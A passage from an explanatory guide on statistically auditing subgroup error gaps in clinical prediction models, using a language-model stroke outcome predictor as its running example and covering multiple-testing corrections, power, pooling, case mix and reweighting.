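The table below does the same for four comparisons. The MAE for everyone aged 80 or under is 0.92, which is the average of the three younger bands' MAEs weighted by band size.

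| Comparison | Gap in MAE (95% CI) | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 against the rest | 0.40 (0.16 to 0.64) | 3.2 | 0.001 |
| Thrombectomy against none | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.48) | 2.5 | 0.013 |
| Longest against shortest quarter of summaries | 0.22 (−0.04 to 0.48) | 1.65 | 0.10 |
| Women against men | 0.05 (−0.14 to 0.24) | 0.5 | 0.61 |

These results are approximate. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Tip for data extraction for meta-analysis* gives the same conversion, with a caution about groups of fewer than 60. Cochrane's handout *Analysing continuous data* (2021) limits it to symmetrical intervals and more than 100 patients. Several of the stroke groups have between 80 and 100 patients, the youngest group has 30, and some of the intervals are slightly lopsided. Liu and colleagues could run exact tests on the individual errors.

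The study's abstract describes performance as consistent across sex and age, with "slightly higher error" for older patients, thrombectomy patients and longer summaries. The recalculation gives fairly strong evidence for the age gap but weak evidence for the length gap. The extra error of 0.40 for patients over 80 is also not slight when the overall MAE is 1.01. It is equivalent to missing by one additional point for two in every five of these patients.

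### Correcting for several tests

If the model had no real gaps and an auditor ran four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. Two common corrections for this give different results for thrombectomy.

With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor divides the 5% by the number of tests, here four, so each p-value has to be below 0.0125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the auditor sorts the p-values and gives each its own limit: 0.05 × 1/4 for the smallest, 0.05 × 2/4 for the next, and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then accepts that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value. This aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the accepted gaps on average, which is a looser standard than Bonferroni's.

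| Comparison | p | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 against the rest | 0.0012 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Thrombectomy against none | 0.0128 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Longest against shortest quarter | 0.099 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| Women against men | 0.61 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 |

The p-value for the thrombectomy gap is 0.0003 above the Bonferroni threshold and well below the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold. The published figures are too imprecise to settle the Bonferroni result, because they are rounded to two decimals and the true p-value could be anywhere from about 0.008 to 0.02. The study's table of patient characteristics also lists 294 thrombectomy patients in the test set, while the subgroup analysis has 288, and six patients could change the result for a group of 84.

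The number of tests can matter more than the choice of correction. Comparing every pair of age bands and every pair of note-length quarters, plus sex and treatment, would take 14 tests. The thrombectomy gap would then fail both corrections, because its p-value would exceed even the Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 0.011. The gaps between patients over 80 and the two middle age bands (p of about 0.002 and 0.003) would pass both.

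Liu and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg when they compared models. It suits an audit meant to find where to look next, since a false lead only means some extra checking. By that standard, the thrombectomy gap deserves a follow-up. Anyone who wants to report as a finding that the model is worse after thrombectomy should meet the stricter standard, and the data from these 372 patients don't settle whether it is worse.

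### A comparison chosen after seeing the results

The p-value of 0.001 for patients over 80 is too small. Liu and colleagues set up four age bands and did not single out the oldest in their description, so comparing it with the rest is a natural choice only after seeing that it has the largest error. As with a cut point chosen after seeing the errors, the test then makes the gap look more unusual than it is, because one of the four bands will have the largest error even if they differ only by chance. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* lists more false positives, too little power and misinterpretation as risks of unplanned subgroup analyses in trials.

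It is fairer to test whether the four bands differ at all, without singling one out. The auditor measures how many standard errors each band is from their common average, squares the four results and adds them up, which gives about 11.3 here. If the model were equally accurate in all four bands, a total this large would occur about 1% of the time. This p-value is roughly ten times the earlier one but still below both corrected thresholds for four tests. The age gap is therefore probably real, but its size is less certain than the interval from 0.16 to 0.64 suggests, because picking the worst band tends to exaggerate the gap.

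The errors do not rise steadily with age either, going from 1.03 to 0.90 to 0.91 and then to 1.32. The figure for patients under 46 comes from only 30 people, and its interval runs from 0.70 to 1.40, so the youngest patients could have the lowest error or one as high as the oldest. It is fair to say from these data that error is higher over 80, but not that it rises with age. Error does rise with each quarter of note length, but the steps are small, and a test for a steady trend across all four quarters also gives a p-value of about 0.10.

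### How many patients a gap needs

A p-value of 0.10 can mean that there is no gap or that the study was too small to find one. Power is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of patients this takes in each of two equal groups is

n per group = 15.7 × s² ÷ d²

Here d is the gap and s is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how much they vary between patients. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For the stroke study, s is the overall standard error times the square root of the number of patients: (0.19 ÷ 3.92) × √372, or about 0.93. A gap of 0.22 between the longest and shortest summaries therefore needs

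15.7 × 0.93² ÷ 0.22² ≈ 280 patients per quarter

The study had about 93 patients per quarter, so its power to detect a real gap of 0.22 was somewhat over a third. Four quarters of 280 make 1,120 patients, almost exactly the number the test set would have had if the 937 excluded patients had had 90-day scores and the same 80% share had gone to testing.

Because n is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, small gaps take many patients to detect. A gap of 0.05, the difference between men and women, would need over 5,000 patients of each sex. There is no need to detect a gap that small, so when auditors plan a study they should enter the smallest gap that would change what the hospital does, rather than the gap they observed.

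The formula also works the other way round. With the group sizes fixed, the auditor can solve it for d and get the smallest gap the study could reliably detect. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, recommend reporting this figure next to every observed gap, along with the ratio of the two. For the stroke study, with the formula adjusted for unequal groups, the results are:

| Comparison | Observed gap | Smallest gap with 80% power | Ratio |
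|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 against the rest | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Thrombectomy against none | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Longest against shortest quarter | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| Women against men | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.2 |

Only the age gap is larger than the smallest gap the study could reliably detect. The interval for sex rules out a large gap, but it extends to 0.24, so the model could be worse for women by as much as it seems to be for patients with long summaries.

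Roy and colleagues tested their approach on simulated patients with 16 diseases. They measured the gaps between groups in the share of true cases caught and in the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, then took the larger of the two. The gap between age groups was 0.11 and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 true cases, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.33 or more. They warn against reading the result as evidence that age makes no difference. The gap by race was larger than the gap by access to food (0.27 against 0.19), but it was significant for only 11 diseases, while the food gap was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about 9 true cases, compared with 123 in the smallest food-access group.

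The same problem arises with real patients in *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence*, where Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues (2026) used a language model to determine from years of notes whether and when a patient's cancer had come back. Results were similar across racial groups, but 363 of the 398 patients were White. The power to detect a 10-point gap in F1 was between 0.09 and 0.13, so the study would have missed such a gap about nine times in ten. Hoelzle and colleagues conclude that the similar results reflect who was in the study and do not confirm that the model works equally well for everyone. They are less careful about age, attributing lower precision among patients aged 30 to 55 to the small size of that group, which had 13 people. That is too few to show whether the model is worse for them.

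Small groups can cause false alarms as well as missed gaps. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) describes an audit of how far two models disagree in 158 groups of intensive care patients. The largest estimated disagreement was for heart patients aged 80 or over, but that group, with 581 patients, was too small for adequate power. Power was adequate for 75% of the groups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no real disagreement, the method falsely detected disagreement in 61% of runs. The standard formulas for intervals and p-values assume larger samples, and in the simulations they were approximately right only for groups of about 200 patients or more.

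In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), tests detected a simulated gap of fixed size in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends labeling a small group without a significant gap as unresolved rather than fine. An auditor who suspects harm in such a group can collect more data or look at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how staff act on its output.

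### Variation between training runs

The bootstrap intervals in the stroke study hold the model's predictions fixed, so they do not cover how much those predictions would change if the developers rebuilt the model.

Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, measured how gaps between patient groups vary with the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. They studied models that read intensive care notes and predict death in hospital or identify any of 25 conditions. They trained each model with 1,000 pairs of seeds and changed nothing else. Among the versions whose overall AUROC on a validation set was within 0.01 of the best, the gaps between men and women and between ethnic groups varied widely, so a developer could get a model that looks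 fair or unfair depending on the seed.

Much of this variation came from the size of the test groups. For the 25 conditions, the test set had 3,552 White patients but only 159 Hispanic and 95 Asian patients. When Amir and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, the results for men and for White patients varied about as much as those for the minorities. Picking the fairest seed did not help, because for most tasks a version's fairness on the validation patients predicted little or nothing about its fairness on the test patients.

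The stroke method involves no training, so it has no training seed, but its results could vary in a similar way with the wording of the instructions and any randomness in how the model writes its rationale. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, but there is a hint of this variation in their results. In an abstract for a 2026 neurology meeting, they give results for all 464 patients. The MAE of the main method barely moved, from 1.01 to 1.00, but the MAE of the version without reasoning rose from 1.20 to 1.28. The 92 additional patients could account for this rise only if their MAE was about 1.6. More likely, the two versions without reasoning differed in some way, perhaps in their instructions. Running the whole method five or ten times on the same 372 patients would show whether the gap for patients over 80 is stable.

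### Pooled estimates for small groups

Corrections for multiple testing make it harder for a gap to count as significant, but they don't change the estimate. If the worst of four age bands has an MAE of 1.32 partly by chance, the MAE is still 1.32 after a Bonferroni correction. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) discusses hierarchical models, an alternative that the statisticians Gelman, Hill and Yajima advocate. A hierarchical model estimates all the groups together and pulls each estimate towards the common average, moving the noisiest estimates furthest.

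The regression that Herlihy and colleagues used for combinations of sex, age and ethnicity rests on the same idea. The reason it works is that

average squared error of an estimate = bias² + variance

A group's own figure has no bias but a high variance if the group is small. The opposite extreme is to give every group the overall average. *SureMap* (2024) includes this as a baseline: it is biased unless all groups really are the same, but its variance is so low that it can do well when groups are very small. A pooled estimate is a compromise between the two:

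pooled estimate = w × group's own figure + (1 − w) × common average

w = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + group's standard error²)

For the four age bands in the stroke study, a standard method estimates the variance between groups at about 0.026 and the common average MAE at 1.03. Patients over 80 have a squared standard error of 0.0126, so w, the weight on their own MAE, is 0.026 ÷ (0.026 + 0.0126), or about 0.67. Their pooled MAE is 0.67 × 1.32 + 0.33 × 1.03 = 1.22. The MAEs for the two middle bands are more precise, so they change only from 0.90 to 0.92 and from 0.91 to 0.93. For patients under 46, w is only 0.45, but their MAE already equals the average, so it stays at 1.03. Pooling reduces the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 46 to 64 from 0.42 to 0.30.

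This is probably a better guess at what the hospital would see in its next patients, but pooling can hide part of a real gap, and with only four groups the variance between them is a rough estimate. Pooling also makes the groups' estimates correlated, so an auditor can no longer compare two of them with the simple z formula. *Model-based metrics* (2021) reports much narrower intervals for small groups from a related method, but notes the same problem. An audit should therefore give the raw figures next to the pooled ones.

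### What the audit left out

Liu and colleagues give subgroup results only for their own method. GPT-4.1 and the three other comparators made predictions for the same 372 patients, so calculating their errors by age, treatment and note length would take little work. If all five models did worse for patients over 80, the cause would probably be the patients or their records rather than LLaMA-3-8B.

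They also look at age, treatment and length one at a time, although these may be related. Suppose that 90% of the patients with the longest summaries had a thrombectomy, compared with 60% of those with the shortest. (These shares are invented, as the study doesn't report them.) With a thrombectomy gap of 0.27, the difference in treatment alone would produce a length gap of 0.30 × 0.27 = 0.08, over a third of the observed 0.22. To separate the effects, an auditor can fit one regression to the individual errors:

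error = a + b₁ × (over 80) + b₂ × (thrombectomy) + b₃ × (summary length) + remaining variation

b₃ estimates how much the error rises with note length among patients of the same age group and treatment. In medical imaging, *Fairboard* (2026) includes sex, age, diagnosis, extent of surgery and other factors in one regression, covering 18 models that mark out regions in scans of 569 patients. The regression also allows for some patients being harder for every model and some models being worse for every patient. The stroke study has enough patients for the simpler regression, though its intervals are wide.

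The third omission is a baseline predictor. The median mRS score among the 372 test patients is 3, and the published counts for each score are enough to work out the result of predicting 3 for everyone:

(42 × 3 + 56 × 2 + 45 × 1 + 83 × 0 + 75 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 41 × 3) ÷ 372 = 1.45

The model's MAE of 1.01 is therefore about 30% better than guessing, while the conventional model's MAE of 1.28 is only 12% better. The model was within one point for 74% of patients, compared with 55% for predicting 3 every time. Kapoor and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, a simple model with only age and stroke severity. It predicted the exact 90-day score for 28% of patients, compared with 35% for their best language model (p = 0.08). They didn't report results by subgroup and left fairness evaluation to future work.

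The overall baseline cannot show whether patients over 80 are harder to predict, because their outcomes may be more or less spread out than everyone else's. Calculating a baseline for that group requires the number of patients over 80 at each mRS score, but the study reports those counts only for the whole test set.

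## Telling a faulty model from a harder group

Because of case mix, even a model that made the best possible use of its inputs would have larger errors in some groups than in others. A gap in error can therefore come from the model, the make-up of the group, or both. An auditor has to separate these causes because retraining can correct a faulty model but cannot make a group's outcomes more predictable.

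### How case mix moves the MAE

Consider two invented groups of ten stroke patients, with these mRS scores after 90 days:

- Group A: 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4
- Group B: 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6

If a baseline predicts the same score for everyone in a group, the group's median gives the lowest MAE. In group A the median is 2, the ten errors add up to 9, and the MAE is 0.9. In group B, predicting either 3 or 4 gives errors that add up to 18, so the MAE is 1.8. Group B's baseline MAE is twice as large because its outcomes are more spread out.

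Now suppose a model has an MAE of 0.7 in group A and 1.2 in group B. On these figures alone, it works worse for group B. But it also removes a larger share of the baseline error there:

improvement = 1 − model's MAE ÷ baseline MAE

group A: 1 − 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 22%

group B: 1 − 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 33%

An audit should report both comparisons. Patients in group B get less reliable prognoses, even though the model improves more on guessing for them. The 33% improvement also doesn't prove that the model is as good as it could be in group B, because the baseline depends only on how spread out the outcomes are. If most of the patients who died had obvious warning signs in their records, a better model might reach an MAE of 0.8, and 1.2 would be a poor result.

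### How case mix moves the AUROC

The AUROC depends on how much risk varies within a group. If everyone in a group has nearly the same risk, even a perfect model has little basis for ranking one patient above another.

A short derivation shows how large this effect can be. The log-odds of a risk p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so a risk of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that its log-odds follow a normal distribution among patients who go on to have the outcome, with mean m₁, and another among those who do not, with mean m₀. Both have the standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, patients to whom the model gives log-odds of x have

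true log-odds = constant + x × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ s²

Perfect calibration means that the true log-odds are x itself, so the number multiplying x has to be 1, and m₁ − m₀ = s². Now draw one patient with the outcome and one without. The difference between their log-odds is normal, with mean s² and standard deviation s√2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(s² ÷ (s√2)) = Φ(s ÷ √2)

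Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With s = 1.5 the AUROC is Φ(1.06) = 0.86, and with s = 1.0 it is Φ(0.71) = 0.76. The model is perfectly calibrated in both cases, and its AUROC is 0.10 lower in the second case only because the patients are more alike.

*Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) derived a more general version of this formula and checked it on 9,298 people in Ontario who had had a heart attack. For a model with 33 predictors of death within 30 days, the formula gave an AUROC of 0.855, and the actual figure was 0.853. For a model with age alone, it gave 0.790 against an actual 0.759, so it is less accurate when the predictor is far from normally distributed. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses the formula in reverse, to work out from a published AUROC how much of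 the variation in risk a model captures.

Real models show the same pattern, though less cleanly. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a meta-analysis of heart risk scores, found that AUROC appeared to rise with the spread of ages in a study and fall with the average age. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.78 between a subgroup's AUROC and how often its members had the outcomes, after leaving out Hispanic patients. The paper describes this as consistent with case mix but not proof of it. The formula above does not include outcome frequency, so if case mix is the cause, the groups with more events probably also had less varied risks.

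Calibration can help tell a faulty model from a harder group. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024), prognostic models usually predict effects from causes, such as a later heart attack from age and cholesterol. Groups with different mixes of these causes can have different AUROCs, but if the same causes carry the same risk in every group, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated in all of them. Diagnostic models usually predict causes from effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. If a disease is more common in one group but produces the same symptoms, the AUROC stays the same and the calibration changes. For a prognostic model, a calibration gap between groups is therefore a stronger warning than an AUROC gap.

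Van Amsterdam tested half of this theory on 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The change in AUROC between the original study and the validation varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no usable calibration figures. The theory also assumes that a disease looks the same wherever it occurs. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) treats sensitivity, specificity and AUROC as independent of how common the outcome is, which holds only under that assumption. As van Amsterdam notes, systematic reviews of diagnostic models have found that sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease frequency.

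### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's error in a group into three parts. Noise is the error that the best possible prediction from the available inputs would still make. Bias is how far the model's average prediction, over many possible training sets, is from that best prediction. Variance is how much the predictions differ from one training set to another. For squared error, the parts simply add up:

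average squared error = noise + bias + variance

Suppose a type of patient ends at an mRS of 2 half the time and 4 the other half. The best prediction is 3, which is always off by 1 point, so the noise is 1² = 1. A model trained on one sample of patients predicts 3.5, and the same kind of model trained on another sample predicts 4.5. Their average is 4, so the bias is (4 − 3)² = 1. Each prediction is half a point from that average, so the variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The total is 2.25, which equals the average of the four possible squared errors.

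Each group's error splits this way, so the gap in error between two groups does too, and each part needs a different remedy.

| Part of the gap | Usual source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The inputs lack information that affects the outcome in this group | Measure additional variables |
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit this group's pattern as well as everyone else's | Use a more flexible model, or a separate one for the group |
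| Variance | The model learned from too few patients in this group | Add training patients from the group, or use a simpler model |

Fixing one cause of error can worsen another. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, and errors rose in both groups because each model had fewer people to learn from. They also prove that if the noise differs between groups, a model can have equal errors in both only if it gets more information about each person or predicts worse than it could for at least one group.

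The split is hard to measure. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that the best possible prediction is usually unknown, so researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of estimating noise in a task that predicts who earns over $50,000 a year. One method looks for people with nearly identical records but different outcomes, since no model could predict all of them correctly. It gave an unavoidable error of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another method gave 4% or less for both. The two methods agree on which group has more noise but not on how much, so such estimates are a weak basis for declaring a group harder. The split also applies only to squared error and the error rates of yes/no predictions, not to the MAE, so an auditor of mRS predictions would have to use squared errors here.

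In practice, auditors look for indirect evidence. They can run five checks, listed here from least to most work: calculating a baseline predictor for each group, testing several models on the same groups, comparing similar patients across groups, plotting learning curves, and reading the cases the model got wrong.

### Baselines and other models

For the MAE, the baseline is the median guess worked out above. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 in every group, so it can't show how hard a group is. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) recommends a more useful benchmark, which simulates each patient's outcome at least 100 times, using their predicted risk as the probability. The AUROC on the simulated outcomes is what the model would achieve with these patients if its predicted risks were correct.

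Nieboer and colleagues applied this benchmark to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. The model's AUROC was 0.71 in the trial used to build it, 0.68 in the SLIN study and 0.69 in the SAP study. Patients in SLIN had less varied risks, and the benchmark there was 0.69, so case mix explains nearly all of the drop. Patients in SAP had more varied risks, and the benchmark was 0.74. Refitting the model to the SAP patients raised its AUROC to 0.74, which means that the original weights were wrong for them. Nieboer and colleagues compared whole studies, but an auditor can do the same calculation separately for patients over 80 and for everyone else.

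Because this benchmark relies on the model's own predictions, a model that ignores an important predictor can match it exactly while a different model does much better. Auditors can check for this by running other models on the same patients. A gap that appears with only one model probably comes from that model. The comparison also avoids the need to measure noise, which is the same for every model with the same inputs and cancels out when an auditor subtracts one model's error from another's.

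*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes such a comparison for several heart risk models. An algorithm searched for the patient characteristics that best separated good performance from poor. Age, female sex, blood pressure and Killip class (a bedside grade of heart failure after a heart attack) came up repeatedly across models. A pattern that repeats across models is less likely to come from a fault in one of them. It could still come from a fault they all share, since models trained on the same records lack the same information and learn from the same mistaken diagnoses.

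### Comparing similar patients

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, study when comparisons between groups are misleading. They draw causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects) for several ways in which groups can differ. The table below gives the four simplest ways, with invented medical examples. The last column applies to a model that does not use group membership as an input.

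| How the groups differ | Example | What explains a performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs, but the same inputs mean the same risk | Older patients have more severe strokes | Differences in the inputs |
| The same inputs mean different risks | Older patients more often live alone, which the model's inputs leave out | Neither inputs nor outcomes alone |
| The disease is more common in one group but looks the same | A lung infection spreads in one district | Differences in how common the disease is |
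| The disease is equally common but looks different | Heart attacks cause less typical symptoms in one group | Neither inputs nor outcomes alone |

In all of these situations, even the best possible model may perform better in some groups than in others, so equal performance is a poor test of whether a model is fair or well made. Where differences in inputs or outcomes explain a gap, an auditor can remove their effect by weighting patients so that the groups have the same mix of inputs or outcomes.

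In an invented example, a test set has 300 younger patients, 240 with mild strokes and 60 with severe ones. It also has 100 older patients, 40 with mild strokes and 60 with severe ones.

| Group | MAE, mild strokes | MAE, severe strokes | MAE, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Older | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.28 |

The gap is 0.42. To make the younger group resemble the older one, the auditor divides the older group's share of each severity by the younger group's share:

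weight of a younger patient with a mild stroke = 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5

weight of a younger patient with a severe stroke = 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3

reweighted MAE = (240 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 60 × 3 × 1.5) ÷ (240 × 0.5 + 60 × 3) = 1.18

The gap shrinks to 0.10, so severity accounts for 0.32 of the original 0.42. The weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 60 younger patients with severe strokes now count as 180. By a standard approximation, the 300 weighted patients carry about as much information as 150 unweighted ones.

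Pfohl and colleagues avoid such large weights by reweighting the whole test set, including the older patients, to resemble the older group. Each patient's weight is the probability that a patient with that stroke severity is older, so it cannot exceed 1. The weight is 40 ÷ 280 for mild strokes and 60 ÷ 120 for severe ones. This gives an MAE of 1.22 and leaves a gap of 0.06, which is smaller partly because the older patients are now in both of the groups being compared.

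Matching is a simpler alternative. The auditor pairs older patients with younger ones of similar severity and treatment, then compares the model's errors on the two groups. This is easy to explain to clinicians, but it leaves out patients without a close match.

Raw and reweighted figures can both be correct because they describe different populations. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) reports on a model that predicts diabetes from age and body mass index. Its AUROC was 0.743 among 5,752 survey participants and 0.775 after weighting them to represent the population the survey sampled. In a stroke audit, the raw gap is what the hospital's older patients experience, and the reweighted gap is what remains between patients with equally severe strokes.

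Pfohl and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where it mostly behaved as the theory predicts, and on Californian census records. In the census data, differences in people's inputs explained much of the gaps in model performance between ethnic groups for predicting income, but generally not for predicting who has public health insurance. Adding ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs also improved its predictions for nearly every group. These results suggest that the relationship between the other inputs and insurance coverage differed between groups.

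They also warn that the method cannot distinguish a poorly fitted model from a harder group. In the stroke example, the model may have an MAE of about 1.5 for severe strokes because it reads those records badly. That fault would hurt older patients most, since more of them have severe strokes, yet weighting would attribute most of the gap to case mix. Adjusting for too much causes a similar problem. If the inputs include enough detail to identify who is older, hardly any comparable younger patients remain, and adjustment will appear to explain almost any gap.

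Weighting also assumes that the test patients represent the patients the model will be used for. Suppose that 30% of patients in each of two groups have a poor outcome. The hospital can follow up 80% of the patients who did well in each group, but only half of those who did badly in the first group and a quarter in the second. (The follow-up rates are from a simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, and the 30% is invented.) Among the patients followed up, 21% of the first group and 12% of the second will have a poor outcome. A model fitted to these data could be perfectly calibrated on them and still underestimate the risk in both groups, by more in the second. No calculation on the test set alone would reveal this. The missing 90-day scores in the stroke audit could have the same effect.

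### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's error in a group against the number of training patients. Chen and colleagues fit it with

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training patients, α and β set how fast the error falls, and δ is the level at which it flattens out. More patients reduce the first term, which is mainly variance. They don't change δ, which is noise plus any bias that remains.

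Suppose a model is trained on 400 patients from each of two groups and has an error rate of 25% in both. In the first group, the error rate with n training patients is 3 ÷ √n + 0.10, so training on 10,000 patients would reduce it to 13%. In the second, it is 1 ÷ √n + 0.20, so 10,000 patients would reduce it only to 21%. A single audit at 400 patients cannot distinguish these groups, so it cannot show that collecting more data is a good plan only for the first.

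In the income task, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men and women in the rate of missed high earners by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimate that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data, as would a gap of 8 points in the rate of false alarms. They also trained a model to predict death in hospital from the intensive care notes of 25,879 patients. With more training data, errors fell in every ethnic group and some of the gaps narrowed. White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error, so group size alone did not explain the differences in error.

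The extra patients have to be real. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* describes an attempt to correct a shortage of women by oversampling, which adds artificial records based on the women already in the data. The gap between the sexes persisted, and overall performance sometimes fell. Oversampling gives the same women more weight in training but adds no new information about them.

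Sometimes even real data do not close the gap. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, describe a chest X-ray study by Larrazabal and colleagues in which a model trained only on women still did worse for women than for men on some conditions, such as a collapsed lung. A likely reason is that breast tissue obscures part of the image. When Petersen and colleagues trained models to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, replacing some of the men in the training data with women slightly improved the results for both sexes. They suggest that a model can learn more about everyone from examples of a less noisy group.

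### Reading the errors

The last check is to find out what the cases the model got wrong have in common. Chen and colleagues grouped the intensive care notes by topic and found that error rates across ethnic groups ranged from 12% to 30% among cancer patients and from 5% to 20% among heart patients. This narrows the search for a cause to particular wards, where clinicians may know what is missing from the notes.

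Ferracane and Konam (2020), in *Towards Fairness in Classifying Medical Conversations into SOAP Sections*, audited a model that sorts each utterance in a doctor-patient conversation into a section of the medical note, such as the treatment plan, or into none. They compared 18 disadvantaged groups with advantaged ones on five categories. Seven of the 90 comparisons showed a significant gap in favour of the advantaged group, and in each of the seven, only one of the three measures crossed its threshold.

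For five of the seven gaps, that measure was the false omission rate: of the utterances the model left out of a section, the share that belonged there. Ferracane and Konam divided the advantaged group's rate by the disadvantaged group's and flagged ratios below 0.8. They then compared the words and kinds of appointment in the two groups, and excluded the kinds of appointment that were more common in the disadvantaged group.

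| Group and note section | Ratio | Appointments left out | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patients, plan | 0.69 | Cardiology, eye clinic | 0.83 |
| Hispanic women, plan | 0.71 | Allergy | 0.82 |
| Prisoners, plan | 0.71 | Infectious disease | 0.82 |
| Uninsured patients, measurements and observations | 0.67 | Infectious disease | 1.71 |
| Patients aged 65 or over, measurements and observations | 0.69 | Eye clinic | 0.75 |

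Four of the five gaps moved out of the flagged range, and the fifth, for older patients, only shrank. Ferracane and Konam conclude that the type of appointment often lies behind the gaps. The evidence for this is good for Asian and uninsured patients, because the model did worse on the omitted appointments whoever the patient was. The evidence is weak for Hispanic women, because the model did worse on allergy appointments only when the patient was Hispanic, which leaves the gap unexplained. It is also weak for prisoners, because infectious disease appointments were not harder for the model in general. As the paper describes the method, Ferracane and Konam omitted appointments only from the disadvantaged group, which would tend to improve that group's figures whatever the cause of the gap. Removing them from both groups would have been a fairer test.

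The false omission rate also depends on case mix. Suppose a model catches 80% of the utterances about the plan and wrongly includes 10% of all others, for every patient. If such utterances make up 3% of one group's conversations and 5% of another's, the false omission rates are 0.7% and 1.2%. The ratio is 0.59, which would count as a gap even though the model works equally well for both groups. This may be why, in Ferracane and Konam's full results, the ratio also crossed its upper threshold seven times in favour of disadvantaged groups. The most extreme ratio, 4.15, was for psychiatric patients and the section on measurements. The model caught slightly fewer measurement utterances for psychiatric patients than for others, so the ratio probably reflects how rarely psychiatrists take measurements.

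### When "harder" becomes an excuse

A group can look harder because of other people's decisions, so calling it harder can excuse neglect. Petersen and colleagues describe several ways this happens. Hormone levels affect many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women, so if nobody records them, women will be harder to diagnose from the record. Random mistakes in recorded diagnoses raise a group's measured error even when the model is right about the patients. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can hide the error. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group, the model learns to do the same, and a test set with the same mistakes shows no gap. Groups may also reach hospital at a later stage of disease or be tested on different equipment, which makes their records less informative.

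The five checks do not reliably catch any of these problems. If a key measurement is missing, every model will do badly in the group and the learning curve will flatten out at a high error. If patients in a group arrive late and so have more severe disease, adjusting for severity will remove a gap that the delay caused, and an auditor who goes no further will mistake unequal care for a difference in case mix.

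Noise is the error that remains given the information a model has, so better information can reduce it. Finding that a group is harder is therefore a reason to look for new measurements and better labels, and to stop retraining that cannot help. Petersen and colleagues give the example of a skin disease model whose performance gap between skin colours shrank strongly after further training on biopsy-confirmed cases. Ignoring differences in difficulty can also do harm, because many methods that force equal errors across groups do so by making predictions worse for the easier group, without improving them for the harder one.

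This reply is convincing only if somebody looks for the missing information, and Petersen and colleagues accept that there are still no reliable methods for finding the cause of a gap. Some noise will also remain whatever hospitals measure. For example, a patient may have a second stroke a month after going home, which no discharge summary can record. An auditor can rarely tell how much of a gap comes from such noise, so the defensible approach is to report that the group is harder to predict from these inputs and labels, and to list the information clinicians would want about its members that the model was not given.

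## Why error can rise with patient age

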